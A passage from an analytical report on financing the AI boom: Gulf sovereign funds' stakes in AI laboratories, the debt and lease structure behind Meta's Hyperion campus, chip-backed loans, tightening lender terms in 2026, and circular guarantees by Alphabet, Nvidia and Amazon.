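Influence is even harder to measure. Javier Capapé, who edited the IE University study, thinks the funds are increasingly tools of national strategy. MGX's part in the $2.1 billion deal that separated TikTok's American business from its Chinese parent supports that view, because the deal settled a political problem for Washington and MGX could have found investments more closely tied to AI.

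MGX's chief executive, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, has come closest to describing transformative AI. In October 2026 he said that a lack of intelligence no longer holds back human progress, and that people are on the verge of advances beyond anything they have imagined. Sheikh Tahnoon has spoken of a "more sustainable and abundant future for all", according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office (2025). Unlike Son, who has done so many times, neither man gave a date or a definition. Both statements came with announcements about MGX's investments, so they are weak evidence of what the two men expect.

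A small, rich state could sensibly buy shares in AI laboratories as insurance, even if its leaders thought superintelligence unlikely. If AI did replace most human labour, much of the world's income might go to the owners of AI companies, while oil revenue and foreign workers might matter much less to the Gulf. This is a guess about motives, but it fits MGX's habit of buying a stake in every leading laboratory.

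### Pledges and payments

Gulf leaders have promised the United States $1.4 trillion from Abu Dhabi, up to $1 trillion from Saudi Arabia and $500 billion from Qatar. The seven largest and most active Gulf funds invested about $120 billion worldwide in 2025, according to totals from the data company Global SWF (2026). At that pace, they would need about 24 years to invest the full $2.9 trillion, even if they invested only in the United States. The pledges may also include trade and spending by private companies, so they are a poor guide to how much the funds will invest.

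Totals for completed deals can mislead too. IE University associates $42 billion with MGX over 18 months, but it generally counts each deal's full value, including other investors' money. Four sovereign funds joined a $10 billion Databricks round in December 2024, and the study credits each with all $10 billion. EY reports that sovereign funds took part in AI venture deals worth $46 billion in the first nine months of 2025, but that total is an upper limit on what the funds paid.

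Four recent funding rounds (OpenAI's $122 billion, Anthropic's $30 billion and $65 billion, and xAI's $20 billion) raised $237 billion. MGX has aimed to complete about $10 billion of deals a year. If it had spent that much on these rounds, it would have supplied 4 percent of the money. It may well have spent more, because a $20 billion gain on Anthropic implies a large investment. Together, MGX, GIC, QIA, Temasek and other sovereign funds may have supplied about a tenth of the total, and possibly a fifth.

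Their share of construction is smaller. State-owned investors of all kinds, including public pension funds, put $66 billion into AI and digital technology in 2025. Under a narrower definition of AI, Mubadala's part falls from $12.9 billion to $4.9 billion. If the total shrank in proportion, it would be about $25 billion, or 6 percent of what the five American hyperscalers spent that year. Some of the $25 billion bought existing companies, but the money that went into new buildings could, with loans, have supported construction worth several times as much.

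IE University argues that the largest AI rounds "no longer close without sovereign capital". Sovereign funds do take part in those rounds, but that doesn't prove the rounds would have failed without them. When Anthropic listed, investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as it offered. Investors often order more than they want in a popular offering, but even a third of those orders would have more than covered the shares on offer.

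The funds also tend to invest late. In IE University's data on 1,171 venture deals from 2020 to 2025, only 3 percent were investments in private companies that later reached a value of at least $1 billion. Sovereign funds had backed 62 percent of private companies worth more than $50 billion, but only 7 percent of those worth $1–2 billion. They mostly invest in companies that other investors have already backed, so they probably made the AI boom bigger without doing much to start it.

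Sovereign funds have continued to invest outside AI. IFSWF found that technology, including data centres and their power supply, has made up about a quarter of their disclosed direct investment since 2018, while technology companies, broadly defined, make up about half of the S&P 500. This comparison leaves out the funds' ordinary share portfolios, many of which track the market.

### What the Iran war did to Gulf funds

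The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, tested how long Gulf states would keep investing abroad. Iran attacked its neighbours and closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for about a fifth of the world's oil and gas trade. The closure cut the combined export capacity of Kuwait, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the UAE by about 6.7 million barrels a day, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*.

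Oil prices rose, but this helps only countries that can ship their oil. Saudi Arabia and the UAE have pipelines to ports outside the Strait of Hormuz, while Kuwait and Qatar depend on the strait. The World Bank expected both Kuwait's and Qatar's economies to shrink by more than 5 percent in 2026, Semafor reported.

In March, a Gulf official told Reuters that three of the region's four largest economies were reviewing their investments (Mills, Uppal and Maccioni). The UAE said it was keeping to its plans. Patterson pointed out that Gulf governments also had to pay for defence and repairs, including more than $25 billion for damaged energy infrastructure. She warned that American technology companies might have to borrow more if the funds pulled back, since no other group of state investors was as large and as willing to invest.

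The funds did not pull back that spring. Five of the biggest spent almost $26 billion between March and May, a faster average pace than in the five years before the war, according to *The U.S. and Europe feared the Iran conflict would curtail the Gulf’s* (Hancock, 2026). Only QIA slowed, by about $2 billion a quarter. Investors often agree large deals months before they complete them, so the spring figures may partly reflect prewar decisions. MGX's later purchases are better evidence. It joined Anthropic's $65 billion round in May and bought more shares in November.

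PIF began shifting its investment towards Saudi Arabia before the war, with a strategy review in 2025. A long closure of the strait would have been a much harder test for Kuwait and Qatar, but the most active Gulf investor in AI laboratories belongs to Abu Dhabi, which could still export some of its oil.

### The dispute over taking Gulf money

Anthropic at first refused Gulf money on national security and moral grounds, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers. A Mubadala subsidiary still bought a large block of the shares.

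In July 2025, *WIRED* published a leaked memo to staff in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He accepted that this would probably enrich dictators and wrote that he was "not thrilled about it", but that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. He thought the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without some of that money.

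Amodei distinguished between taking a government's money and giving it control of hardware. He still opposed putting the largest training data centres in the Gulf, because an authoritarian state could use powerful AI to gain military advantage or put pressure on democracies. A shareholder with a small stake and no say in the company has no comparable power. He admitted that investors who might fund the next round would have some soft power over Anthropic. He wanted to take what money the company could get without conditions and refuse any conditions investors tried to add.

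Critics accused Anthropic of hypocrisy, as Amodei had predicted. A better objection is that his argument has no obvious limit, since every laboratory can say it must take the money because its rivals will. Amodei himself wrote that the industry had failed to prevent this kind of race. His defenders can reply that if Anthropic alone had refused, the same funds could have invested more in OpenAI and xAI, and Anthropic, which puts more emphasis on safety, could have fallen further behind.

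The worry about enriching autocrats looks fairly small. AFP (2026) reported in May that the UAE's funds manage more than $2 trillion, and MGX's $20 billion gain is about 1 percent of that. Soft power is the more serious concern, because QIA joined an Anthropic round within two months of the memo and MGX has since invested several times. Anthropic's listing should weaken that influence, because it can now sell shares to a much wider group of investors.

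It is less clear how badly Anthropic needed Gulf money. The demand for its shares in November 2026 suggests it could have done without MGX by then, but in July 2025 it was a much smaller company with fewer alternatives. The National (2026) reported that when MGX joined the May round, it said it was supporting Anthropic's "continued investment in safety and interpretability research", along with more computing capacity. Computing costs Anthropic at least $1.25 billion a month, so much of any new money probably goes on chips and data centres, whatever the investor hoped to support.

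## Infrastructure funds and lenders: financing a lease instead of a forecast

Much of the money for data-centre buildings comes from investors who have no stake in an AI laboratory and want rent or interest. Their returns depend more on the tenant's solvency than on a breakthrough in AI. Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* (2026), a law firm's guide for investors, identifies the basic question as "who is paying the rent, and how reliable is that cash flow?"

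Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight". Three months later, Meta agreed to rent a campus that would cost about $27 billion, excluding chips. The campus's funders could disagree with Zuckerberg about superintelligence as long as they trusted Meta to meet its commitments until 2049.

### How Meta financed Hyperion

Meta was already building the Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, when it brought in outside money. In October 2025, it announced that funds managed by the private-credit firm Blue Owl Capital had taken 80 percent of a joint venture that will own the campus, while Meta kept 20 percent (Meta, 2025). They agreed to split the construction costs in the same proportions, so the funds' share is about $21.6 billion. Meta contributed land and half-finished buildings. The funds contributed about $7 billion in cash,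 and the joint venture paid Meta about $3 billion.

The $27 billion covers buildings and long-lived equipment for power, cooling and networking, but not chips. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that computing equipment costs a little over twice as much as everything else, so filling Hyperion would cost roughly $58 billion more. Meta has to find that money separately, and if the chips become obsolete, the joint venture's lenders don't bear the loss.

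Blue Owl borrowed most of its share. A special-purpose vehicle, Beignet Investor LLC, sold $27.3 billion of notes, according to MTS's *Hyperion SPV ($27.3B), Annotated* (2026), a compilation of company statements and press reports. This is more than Blue Owl's $21.6 billion share, probably because the vehicle owes interest for over three years before Meta pays any rent. MTS treats the $7 billion in cash as equity that would absorb losses before the noteholders did. But according to Meta's announcement, some of Blue Owl's capital was debt, so there may be much less equity to absorb losses.

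The investment blogger findvalue23, in *Study*, describes the lease as five four-year periods starting on 1 June 2029. The notes fall due on 30 May 2049, almost exactly when the fifth period ends. If construction runs late, Meta must still pay full rent and gets the money back gradually as credits. Meta also covers any costs beyond 105 percent of the budget, so the joint venture bears only about the first $1.4 billion of an overrun.

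Meta is committed only to the first four years and can then renew or leave. Leases of this kind usually last at least ten years, according to Bisnow. Meta wanted a short lease partly because it doesn't know how much computing power it will need. Its finance chief, Susan Li, had earlier told investors that such deals offered "flexibility should our infrastructure requirements change over time".

The short lease also keeps most of the possible 20 years of rent off Meta's balance sheet, because a tenant generally records as a liability only the rent it is reasonably certain to pay. In *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), economists at the Bank for International Settlements call such arrangements "shadow borrowing", because they work much like debt but mostly sit outside the company's accounts. S&P reportedly counts eight years of Hyperion's rent as Meta's debt, twice the period Meta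 has committed to.

### What happens if Meta leaves

Four years of rent would repay very little of the debt. If the vehicle makes equal yearly payments once rent begins, it needs about $2.5 billion a year to repay the notes by 2049, and most of the early payments go toward interest. The table shows how much it would still owe at the end of each lease period on this schedule.

| End of lease period | Notes still unpaid |
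|---|---|
| 2033 | $24 billion |
| 2037 | $20 billion |
| 2041 | $15 billion |
| 2045 | $9 billion |
| 2049 | Nothing |

Without other protection, lenders could be left in 2033 with a $24 billion claim on specialised buildings in rural Louisiana. Meta therefore gave the joint venture a residual value guarantee, a promise to make up the difference if the campus is worth less than a stated amount when Meta leaves. For example, if that amount were $25 billion in 2033 and the campus were worth only $10 billion, Meta would owe $15 billion.

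The notes run through 20 years of rent, and lenders have a claim on Meta throughout, provided that the guarantee is large enough. The guarantee covers only the first 16 years, but Meta makes its last renewal decision at the end of year 16. If it renews, it owes rent until the notes fall due, and if it leaves, the guarantee should pay.

Meta has not published the cap on the guarantee, or all the conditions under which it would have to pay. Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan, whom MTS cites, says the guaranteed amount always exceeds the outstanding debt. The lenders need that protection because the expected rent is reportedly only about 1.12 times the debt payments. Lenders to a power plant without long-term customers would usually want 1.4 or 1.5 times. S&P nevertheless rates the notes A+, one step below Meta itself, because it relies much more on Meta's promises than on the building.

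### Who bought the notes, and what they earn

PIMCO bought about $18 billion of the notes, roughly two-thirds. BlackRock bought more than $3 billion (Fortune, *Meta's $27 billion bet turns AI compute into Wall Street's hottest new*, 2025), and a small group of other institutions bought the rest.

The notes pay 6.581 percent a year, 2.25 percentage points more than US government bonds paid when Beignet sold the notes. About two weeks later, Meta sold $30 billion of its own bonds, the longest of which paid about 1.1 points more than government bonds. Hyperion's lenders therefore earn a little over one point more than they would by lending to Meta directly, which comes to about $300 million in the first year.

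In return for extra interest, the lenders accept a guarantee with a cap and conditions, and notes they can resell only to large institutions. The extra interest mostly compensates them for the risk of an expensive dispute with Meta. It gives them little protection if Meta goes bankrupt, which would also hurt Meta's ordinary bondholders.

According to MTS, one buyer liked the repayment by instalments because money would come back "even if AI/data centres have issues in the future". Meta's promises allowed this investor to finance one of the world's largest AI campuses while preparing for AI to disappoint.

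### Lending against chips

A loan secured on chips gives the lender less time. The best-known borrower is CoreWeave, a "neocloud" (a company that specialises in renting out AI chips). CoreWeave sets up a special-purpose vehicle, which draws on a loan as it buys chips and repays it from customers' fees. If the fees stop, the lender can take the chips.

CoreWeave arranged a $2.6 billion loan of this kind in August 2026. The loan lasts about five years, but the customer contracts behind it last about three on average (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *The Contracts Run Three Years. CoreWeave's Newest Debt Runs Five*). In the loan's last two years, the lenders depend on customers renewing or on CoreWeave finding new ones.

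Suppose a company buys $100 million of chips with an $80 million loan, which it repays evenly over five years. When the contracts end after three years, it still owes $32 million. If the chips lose their value evenly over seven years, they are then worth $57 million, which covers the debt. If they lose it over four years, they are worth $25 million, which leaves the lender $7 million short. The chips need a life of at least about 4.4 years to cover the debt. Cleary Gottlieb puts the average life of an AI chip at around seven years, but notes that some people think it could be as short as three.

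Chip lenders therefore need a forecast, if only of the demand for old chips a few years from now. Better chips would lower the value of old ones, and a general shortage of computing power would raise it. Hyperion's lenders can mostly ignore both effects as long as Meta pays.

### When the tenant has weak credit

Lenders also have to think harder about AI when the tenant might fail. In November 2025, the developer Applied Digital, whose main tenant was CoreWeave, borrowed $2.35 billion at 9.25 percent. This was roughly 3.75 percentage points more than companies with similar ratings paid, according to Slashdot's *As AI Companies Borrow Billions, Debt Investors Grow Wary*, which summarises a *New York Times* report. A month earlier, Wulf Compute had borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75 percent, with Google backing part of its tenant's rent.

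Applied Digital pays $92.5 million a year in interest on each billion dollars of debt, Wulf Compute pays $77.5 million and the Hyperion vehicle pays about $66 million. The tenant's credit probably explains the largest part of the difference, though the builders' experience and the details of the contracts also explain some of it. When the tenant is weak, lenders have to judge whether anyone else would want the building and on what terms, and their judgment depends on how much demand for AI they expect.

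Borrowers with weak credit still found plenty of lenders in 2026. By late October, developers and neoclouds had raised $37 billion for American data centres from high-yield (junk) bonds. That was more than four times the total for 2025, according to MATR's *Nearly 50% Of 2026 Data Center Bonds Are Junk Bonds* (2026).

Banks more often use project loans, which the borrower repays from the income of a single project. These traditionally come with covenants, which are conditions the borrower must meet or face penalties as severe as early repayment. Property loans often have a cash sweep instead, which puts spare income towards repaying the debt. According to White & Case's *Debt markets evolve as data center boom builds*, large data-centre loans now combine features of both, partly to attract insurers and other lenders familiar with only one type.

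### What infrastructure funds want

An infrastructure fund collects money from pension funds and other institutions to buy things like toll roads, pipelines and power lines. Goldman Sachs' *Private Markets Are Expected to Have a Growing Role in Data Center* (2026) puts the assets of private infrastructure funds at just over $1.7 trillion in September 2025, including almost $400 billion they had not yet invested. Institutions say they choose these funds mainly for diversification, steady income and protection against inflation, and none of these reasons depends on a belief about superintelligence.

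Some of the largest firms were buying data centres before the AI boom. Blackstone bought the operator QTS for about $10 billion in 2021. KKR and Global Infrastructure Partners bought CyrusOne for about $15 billion in early 2022, months before the launch of ChatGPT. The buyers wanted income from cloud computing, which already had large customers on long leases.

Newer funds focus more explicitly on AI. In November 2025, the Canadian investment firm Brookfield launched a fund that aimed to raise $10 billion of equity and buy up to $100 billion of AI infrastructure with additional money from partners and lenders. BlackRock, Global Infrastructure Partners (which BlackRock now owns), Microsoft and MGX started the AI Infrastructure Partnership in September 2024, and Nvidia and xAI joined later. The partnership aims to invest $30 billion of equity, or about $100 billion with borrowing.

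In October 2025, the partnership agreed to make its first big purchase, Aligned Data Centers, which it was buying with MGX from funds managed by the Australian firm Macquarie. Aligned had about five gigawatts of capacity, some of it only planned. Microsoft and Nvidia have reasons beyond the investment return to support such a deal, since Microsoft rents data centres and Nvidia sells chips to fill them, but BlackRock's clients have to rely on the return.

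The funds' leaders sound confident about AI when they announce deals. Doug Ostrover and Marc Lipschultz, who run Blue Owl, said Hyperion reflected "the scale and speed required to power the next generation of AI infrastructure". Speaking to shareholders in October 2026, Michael Arougheti, chief executive of the investment firm Ares, estimated that AI would need more than $5 trillion of capital through 2030, the kind of capital that Ares earns fees for investing.

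When investors worry about risk, the same leaders point to their leases. EconoTimes' *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Ares rents to highly rated cloud companies for 12 to 15 years, with rents that rise with inflation and no right to leave early. Blackstone executives said that 96 percent of their tenants and other counterparties were investment grade. Lipschultz said Blue Owl's leases generally run for 15 to 20 years, although the first lease period at Hyperion, its best-known project, is four years.

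Contracted income seems to drive these investments much more than conviction about AI does. Data Center Frontier's *Meta's $27B Hyperion Campus* describes Hyperion as a "utility-like" asset for Blue Owl, with income from one highly rated tenant. Cembalest reports that Meta guaranteed Blue Owl a minimum return. Meta's announcement does not mention this, but if it is true, even Blue Owl, the campus's main owner, has limited exposure to whether AI succeeds.

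Equity investors in an ordinary leased building still need some view of the future, because much of their profit can depend on what the building is worth when the lease ends. Suppose a fund puts $2 billion into a $10 billion building and borrows the rest, and 15 years of rent exactly repays the loan with interest. If the building is still worth $10 billion, the fund has earned about 11 percent a year. If only the land and the power connection still have value, say $1 billion, it has lost about 4.5 percent a year. The fund is betting that companies will still want large data centres in the 2040s, whether for superintelligence or for ordinary cloud computing.

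Funds also take a risk when they secure land and power before they have a tenant. Blue Owl has close to 14 gigawatts of leased and owned capacity and another 21 gigawatts of projects in its pipeline. The more Blue Owl spends on those projects before tenants sign, the more it risks.

### Chips, leases and debts of different lengths

A data-centre building can last for decades, but the chips in it probably won't. If each set of chips lasts seven years, Meta would need to fill the Hyperion campus about three times during the 20 years it might rent it. Each time, Meta could consider whether the building still suits the latest chips, which may need more power or a different cooling system. White & Case warns that tenants of older sites may move to newer, cheaper ones instead of renewing.

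Long-term debt on a building is fairly safe if the tenant has to keep paying or the developer repays the principal quickly, but it is much riskier if most of the principal is still unpaid when the tenant can leave. A lender to a developer without a guarantee like Meta's could then be left with an empty building that needs expensive work before anyone else will rent it.

A developer may borrow for a few years to pay for construction and plan to refinance once the building earns rent. The ratings agency Moody's warned in October 2026 that a large volume of private-credit loans across many industries falls due between 2027 and 2029. A data centre still waiting for electricity may have little income to show new lenders just when many other companies are also seeking loans.

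### What lenders demanded in late 2026

Lenders became more demanding in the autumn of 2026. Mills (2026), using *Financial Times* figures, reports in *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects from economic* that new AI-related debt worldwide fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September. Borrowing then recovered for the strongest borrowers. MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026) counts another $67 billion in debt from Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and other companies between late October and early November. Developers with weaker credit had to offer lenders better terms.

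In September, CleanSpark (2026), a bitcoin miner that now develops data centres, announced the sale of $2.276 billion of secured notes. The notes paid for a data centre for Meta, but CleanSpark still had to offer 7.875 percent interest and sell them for 98.5 cents on the dollar, according to 董静's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. The company also agreed to repay the principal in instalments, which leaves less debt to refinance at the end. All four high-yield data-centre bond sales since July were at a discount, compared with three of the ten in the previous 12 months.

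Lenders were willing to buy on these terms. Asset managers ordered about $10 billion of CleanSpark's notes, more than four times the amount on offer, according to 东方财富网's *Meta关联数据中心垃圾债因需求火爆而溢价发行* (2026). A strong tenant no longer guaranteed a developer cheap debt, but a developer could still build by offering lenders good enough terms.

Investors also wanted protection in case a building had no electricity. The first term on Morgan Stanley's wish list for data-centre bonds was that the tenant should start paying rent when the developer delivers the building's shell, whether or not it has power. Only one of 20 high-yield data-centre bonds included this term, according to 新闻眼's *摩根士丹利：蓝潮冻结数据中心建设* (2026), a reposted Chinese blog article.

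Oracle showed in September why lenders might want that term. Power for its New Mexico campus was late, so it sent the developer, a Blue Owl company, a force majeure notice, claiming that events outside its control excused or delayed its obligations. People familiar with the project's $18 billion loan told reporters that Oracle would owe rent even if the power never came. The notice still made some banks nervous about the wording of other contracts. By mid-October, Mills reported, about $18 billion of bank loans for an Oracle campus were under stress.

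Lenders in Asia were also asking whether a building was ready to use. Electricity supply, readiness to build and tenant quality were becoming decisive there, according to *Data centre lenders tighten scrutiny as Asia's power constraints bite* (Asthana, 2026). Moody's noted that even a finished building may lack power or paying users, and advised checking that it is operating and generating cash.

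Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) describes lenders testing whether projects could survive a recession and checking contracts for clauses that would let a tenant cut its commitment or leave if deadlines were missed. Some companies had to offer more security. The neocloud Nebius dropped plans for a high-yield bond and took a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup. None of the reported terms concerned how safely the tenant develops AI.

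But not all lenders were getting tougher. On 1 December, Asthana (2026) warned in *Data-centre debt faces a reckoning over leverage and refinancing* that competition to finance digital infrastructure was putting pressure on lenders' protections. Lenders competing for deals may drop terms they would insist on in a weaker market.

A lender that already has too many similar loans can also refuse one it considers safe. Reuters found that by November some banks were reluctant to finance new projects, even those backed by Google or Anthropic. Chris Poggi, a finance lawyer at Ropes & Gray, said that debt investors' "books have become full". Blackstone's QTS set out in October to borrow about $800 million, but some investors wanted a higher return and others already held a lot of QTS debt. In November, QTS cut the deal to about $300 million instead of paying more, according to Ad Valorem's *QTS Cuts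 Its AI Debt Sale By About 60%* (2026), an AI-generated summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

These limits are pushing borrowing towards private credit. Bank of America expects credit markets to supply $685 billion of AI debt in 2027, about 31 percent more than in 2026, with nearly all of the increase coming from private lenders. White & Case says private credit usually costs 1.5 to 2 percentage points more than a bank's construction loan, which adds $15 million to $20 million a year for every billion dollars borrowed.

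## Guarantees, supplier investment and circular deals

A developer whose tenant has weak credit can pay lenders a higher interest rate or find a company with stronger credit to back the tenant. This backing often makes the debt cheaper, as Google's support probably did for Wulf Compute.

A guarantee, or backstop, is a promise to pay if somebody else doesn't, and it changes whose beliefs matter. In the hypothetical $50 billion campus, the lender recovers only $35 billion of its $40 billion loan if superintelligence does not arrive. If a financially strong company promises to cover the missing $5 billion, the lender can charge ordinary interest without having an opinion about AI. Whether the campus gets built then depends on the guarantor's opinion of AI, or on its wish to sell something.

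The guarantor is often also the tenant's supplier and shareholder. In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer who spends the money on the supplier's products. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

### Alphabet's promise for Fluidstack's rent

TeraWulf, the parent of Wulf Compute, is a bitcoin miner that now builds AI data centres. Fluidstack, a young neocloud, leases space from TeraWulf in New York state and sells computing power to larger AI companies. In August 2025, TeraWulf announced ten-year leases that would bring in about $6.7 billion. Google promised to cover up to about $3.2 billion of what Fluidstack owes and received warrants for roughly 14 percent of TeraWulf.

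Two months later Wulf Compute borrowed $3.2 billion, almost exactly the size of Google's promise, so the lenders had much less reason to worry about whether Fluidstack would survive.

If an AI company's revenue disappoints and it stops paying Fluidstack, Fluidstack may stop paying TeraWulf. Google then has to pay, up to the limit of its guarantee, and its warrants lose value at the same time. TeraWulf's shareholders lose any rent above that limit unless a new tenant replaces it. If the AI company were Anthropic, Alphabet would also lose in other ways, because it owns Anthropic shares and supplies Anthropic with its own chips, as 冀文超 notes in *当科技巨头成为“影子银行”* (2026).

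TeraWulf's balance sheet shows the buildings and the debt, and Fluidstack's shows the leases once they begin. Alphabet's shows the warrants, but most of the backstop appears only in the notes to its accounts. Under American accounting rules, a guarantor usually records a small estimated value for its promise at the start and records a loss only when one becomes probable. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Meta, for instance, has recorded no liability for its guarantee on the Hyperion campus because it considers payment improbable. The paper also finds from company filings that by mid-2026 Alphabet had given data-centre companies $43.8 billion of credit backstops, more than 13 times its original promise for Fluidstack.

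### Nvidia and the Ohio campus

Nvidia is backing OpenAI's 20-year lease on the campus that SoftBank's SB Energy plans to build in Ohio. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026), Nvidia will support the first 4.25 of the eight gigawatts that OpenAI is renting and has an option on the other 3.75. It is also investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy, whose shareholders already include SoftBank and OpenAI. Nvidia committed $30 billion to OpenAI's February 2026 funding round as well, so it owns part of both the tenant and the landlord.

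The guarantee that Nvidia signed in August is limited to $105 billion, much less than the company had considered. In July, Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*, described talks about a $250 billion guarantee and another $350 billion of financing for chips.

OpenAI pays rent to SB Energy, which uses it to repay lenders. If OpenAI defaults on a lease or becomes insolvent, SB Energy must first try to find another tenant at the same price, then try to sell. Dina (2026), citing Nvidia's regulatory filing, explains in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* that Nvidia covers only the remaining shortfall. OpenAI has agreed to repay whatever Nvidia pays out, but that promise might be worth little because Nvidia pays only when OpenAI has failed to meet its own obligations.

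Dina describes the guarantee as covering the value of the buildings instead of the rent. NVIDIA's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* describes it more broadly, listing "defined portions of lease and power payments" as well as a promise about residual value. The guarantee's $105 billion limit also suggests that it covers more than construction. At Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $13 billion per gigawatt, the buildings and power supply for 4.25 gigawatts would cost about $55 billion, roughly half the limit.

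The guarantee takes effect in stages between 2028 and 2030, as the data centres enter service, and then shrinks over 20 years. Until each data centre enters service, SB Energy's owners and lenders bear its construction risk. SB Energy records the campus and its debt on its balance sheet, and OpenAI will record each lease as a liability when the lease starts. Nvidia records its SB Energy shares as an asset and discloses the guarantee's $105 billion maximum, but does not count that amount as debt.

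In return, Nvidia gets to supply all the AI chips. Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* points out that this shuts rival chip companies AMD and Broadcom out of the largest campus in OpenAI's pipeline. Nvidia expects each generation of chips at the site to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue, according to 李's *英伟达掷15亿美元入股SB Energy ，锁定8GW AI算力，OpenAI将成为唯一租户*.

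With that much to gain, Nvidia doesn't need to be very sure that OpenAI will succeed. Suppose Nvidia would make a $75 billion profit on one generation of chips if OpenAI does well, and would sell nothing and pay the full $105 billion if OpenAI fails. The guarantee is worth giving as long as the chance of failure is below 75/180, or about 42 percent. If OpenAI would have bought four-fifths of those chips anyway, the guarantee adds only $15 billion of profit, and the threshold falls to 15/120, or 12.5 percent. Nvidia probably does consider a collapse unlikely, but it could offer the guarantee while having considerable doubts about OpenAI and without believing in superintelligence.

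### Guarantees on the chips themselves

Chip designers also often promise lenders that chips will keep a certain resale value, which helps AI companies borrow to buy them. The Federal Reserve's November 2026 report describes this practice, according to EconoTimes and 樊. In the earlier chip loan example, $32 million was still unpaid when the customer contracts ended, and the chips were worth only $25 million. A designer that had guaranteed a value of $32 million would owe the $7 million difference.

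If old chips lose value because new ones are much better, the designer is probably selling plenty of new chips and can afford to pay. But if they lose value because demand for computing power has dropped, the designer has to pay just as its own sales are falling.

### Cloud companies that invest in their customers

冀文超 reports that Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI and is its largest cloud provider.

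Amazon pays Anthropic for shares, and Anthropic pays Amazon for computing. By the end of 2024, Amazon had agreed to invest a total of $8 billion, though it had not yet paid all of it, and it has promised more since. Anthropic's cloud commitment averages $10 billion a year, so $8 billion would pay for less than ten months of it. Anthropic has to get most of the money from its users or from other investors.

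If Anthropic's revenue disappointed, it might ask to delay or reduce its purchases. Amazon's shares in Anthropic would lose value, and Amazon would be left with chips and buildings it had bought partly for Anthropic. The shares, chips and buildings are on Amazon's balance sheet, as is any debt that paid for them. Anthropic's future payments are not on either company's balance sheet. Amazon discloses them in its backlog of signed contracts, and Anthropic discloses them as a purchase commitment.

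Deals like this can make a supplier look more profitable than it is. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of new shares in a laboratory, and the laboratory spends all the money on computing that costs the cloud company $6 billion to provide. The cloud company reports $10 billion of sales and a $4 billion profit, but in effect it has swapped $6 billion of computing for the shares. If the shares are worth $10 billion, the profit is real. If they turn out to be worth $2 billion, the cloud company has lost $4 billion, and it may not report the loss until years after it reported the sales.

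### One shortfall, three losses

A hypothetical chipmaker owns 10 percent of a laboratory valued at $200 billion. It expects to sell the laboratory $30 billion of chips next year, at a profit of $15 billion. It has also guaranteed $12 billion of the value of the laboratory's data centre.

| What the chipmaker loses | Users spend 20 percent less than forecast | Users spend 50 percent less than forecast |
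|---|---|---|
| Value of its shares | $4 billion | $10 billion |
| Profit on chips | $3 billion | $10 billion |
| Payment under the guarantee | Nothing | $7 billion |
| Total | $7 billion | $27 billion |

In the milder case, the laboratory's value and its chip orders both fall by a fifth, but it keeps paying rent. In the severe case, its value halves, it cancels two-thirds of its orders and it stops paying rent. The landlord can then sell the building for only $5 billion. The chipmaker's loss is almost four times as large as in the milder case, although the fall in the laboratory's value is only two and a half times as large. A chipmaker that had only sold chips would have lost $10 billion in the severe case.

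Someone who assessed these risks separately might give each of the three severe losses a 10 percent chance a year. If they were independent, all three would happen together only once in a thousand years. Because they have the same cause, they happen together once in ten years. The average loss is $2.7 billion a year either way, but the shared cause concentrates the losses when the chipmaker's own credit is weakest and the landlord's lenders most need its guarantee, which bankers call wrong-way risk.

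A real chipmaker would also owe money to its own suppliers. Nvidia has promised its suppliers $279 billion for parts and manufacturing capacity, by Cape Fear Advisors' count, and would still owe much of that if customers cancelled their orders.

### What the trillion-dollar totals count

The Federal Reserve found more than $3 trillion of future obligations at Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. Lichtenberg breaks this down into more than $1 trillion of leases that have not started and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contract commitments. Many of the contracts are "take-or-pay", meaning the buyer has to pay even if it doesn't use what it ordered. Fed governor Michael Barr said in a speech that these commitments have grown faster than the companies' recorded debt, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).

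Guarantees for other companies are a small part of the total. Cape Fear Advisors reconstructed the total from the seven companies' filings and got $3.18 trillion, made up of $1.14 trillion of leases, $1.93 trillion of purchase contracts and $115 billion of guarantees. Alphabet had the most guarantees, at $51.4 billion, followed by Broadcom at $29 billion and Meta at $28 billion. Nvidia signed the Ohio guarantee after these filings, and including it raises guarantees to $220 billion, or about 7 percent of the total.

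So most of the $3 trillion is money these companies have agreed to pay for things they intend to use. Some of it has little to do with AI. Alphabet's $707 billion of purchase contracts, for example, includes energy and content. A company that rents a building loses money only to the extent that the building is worth less to it than the rent.

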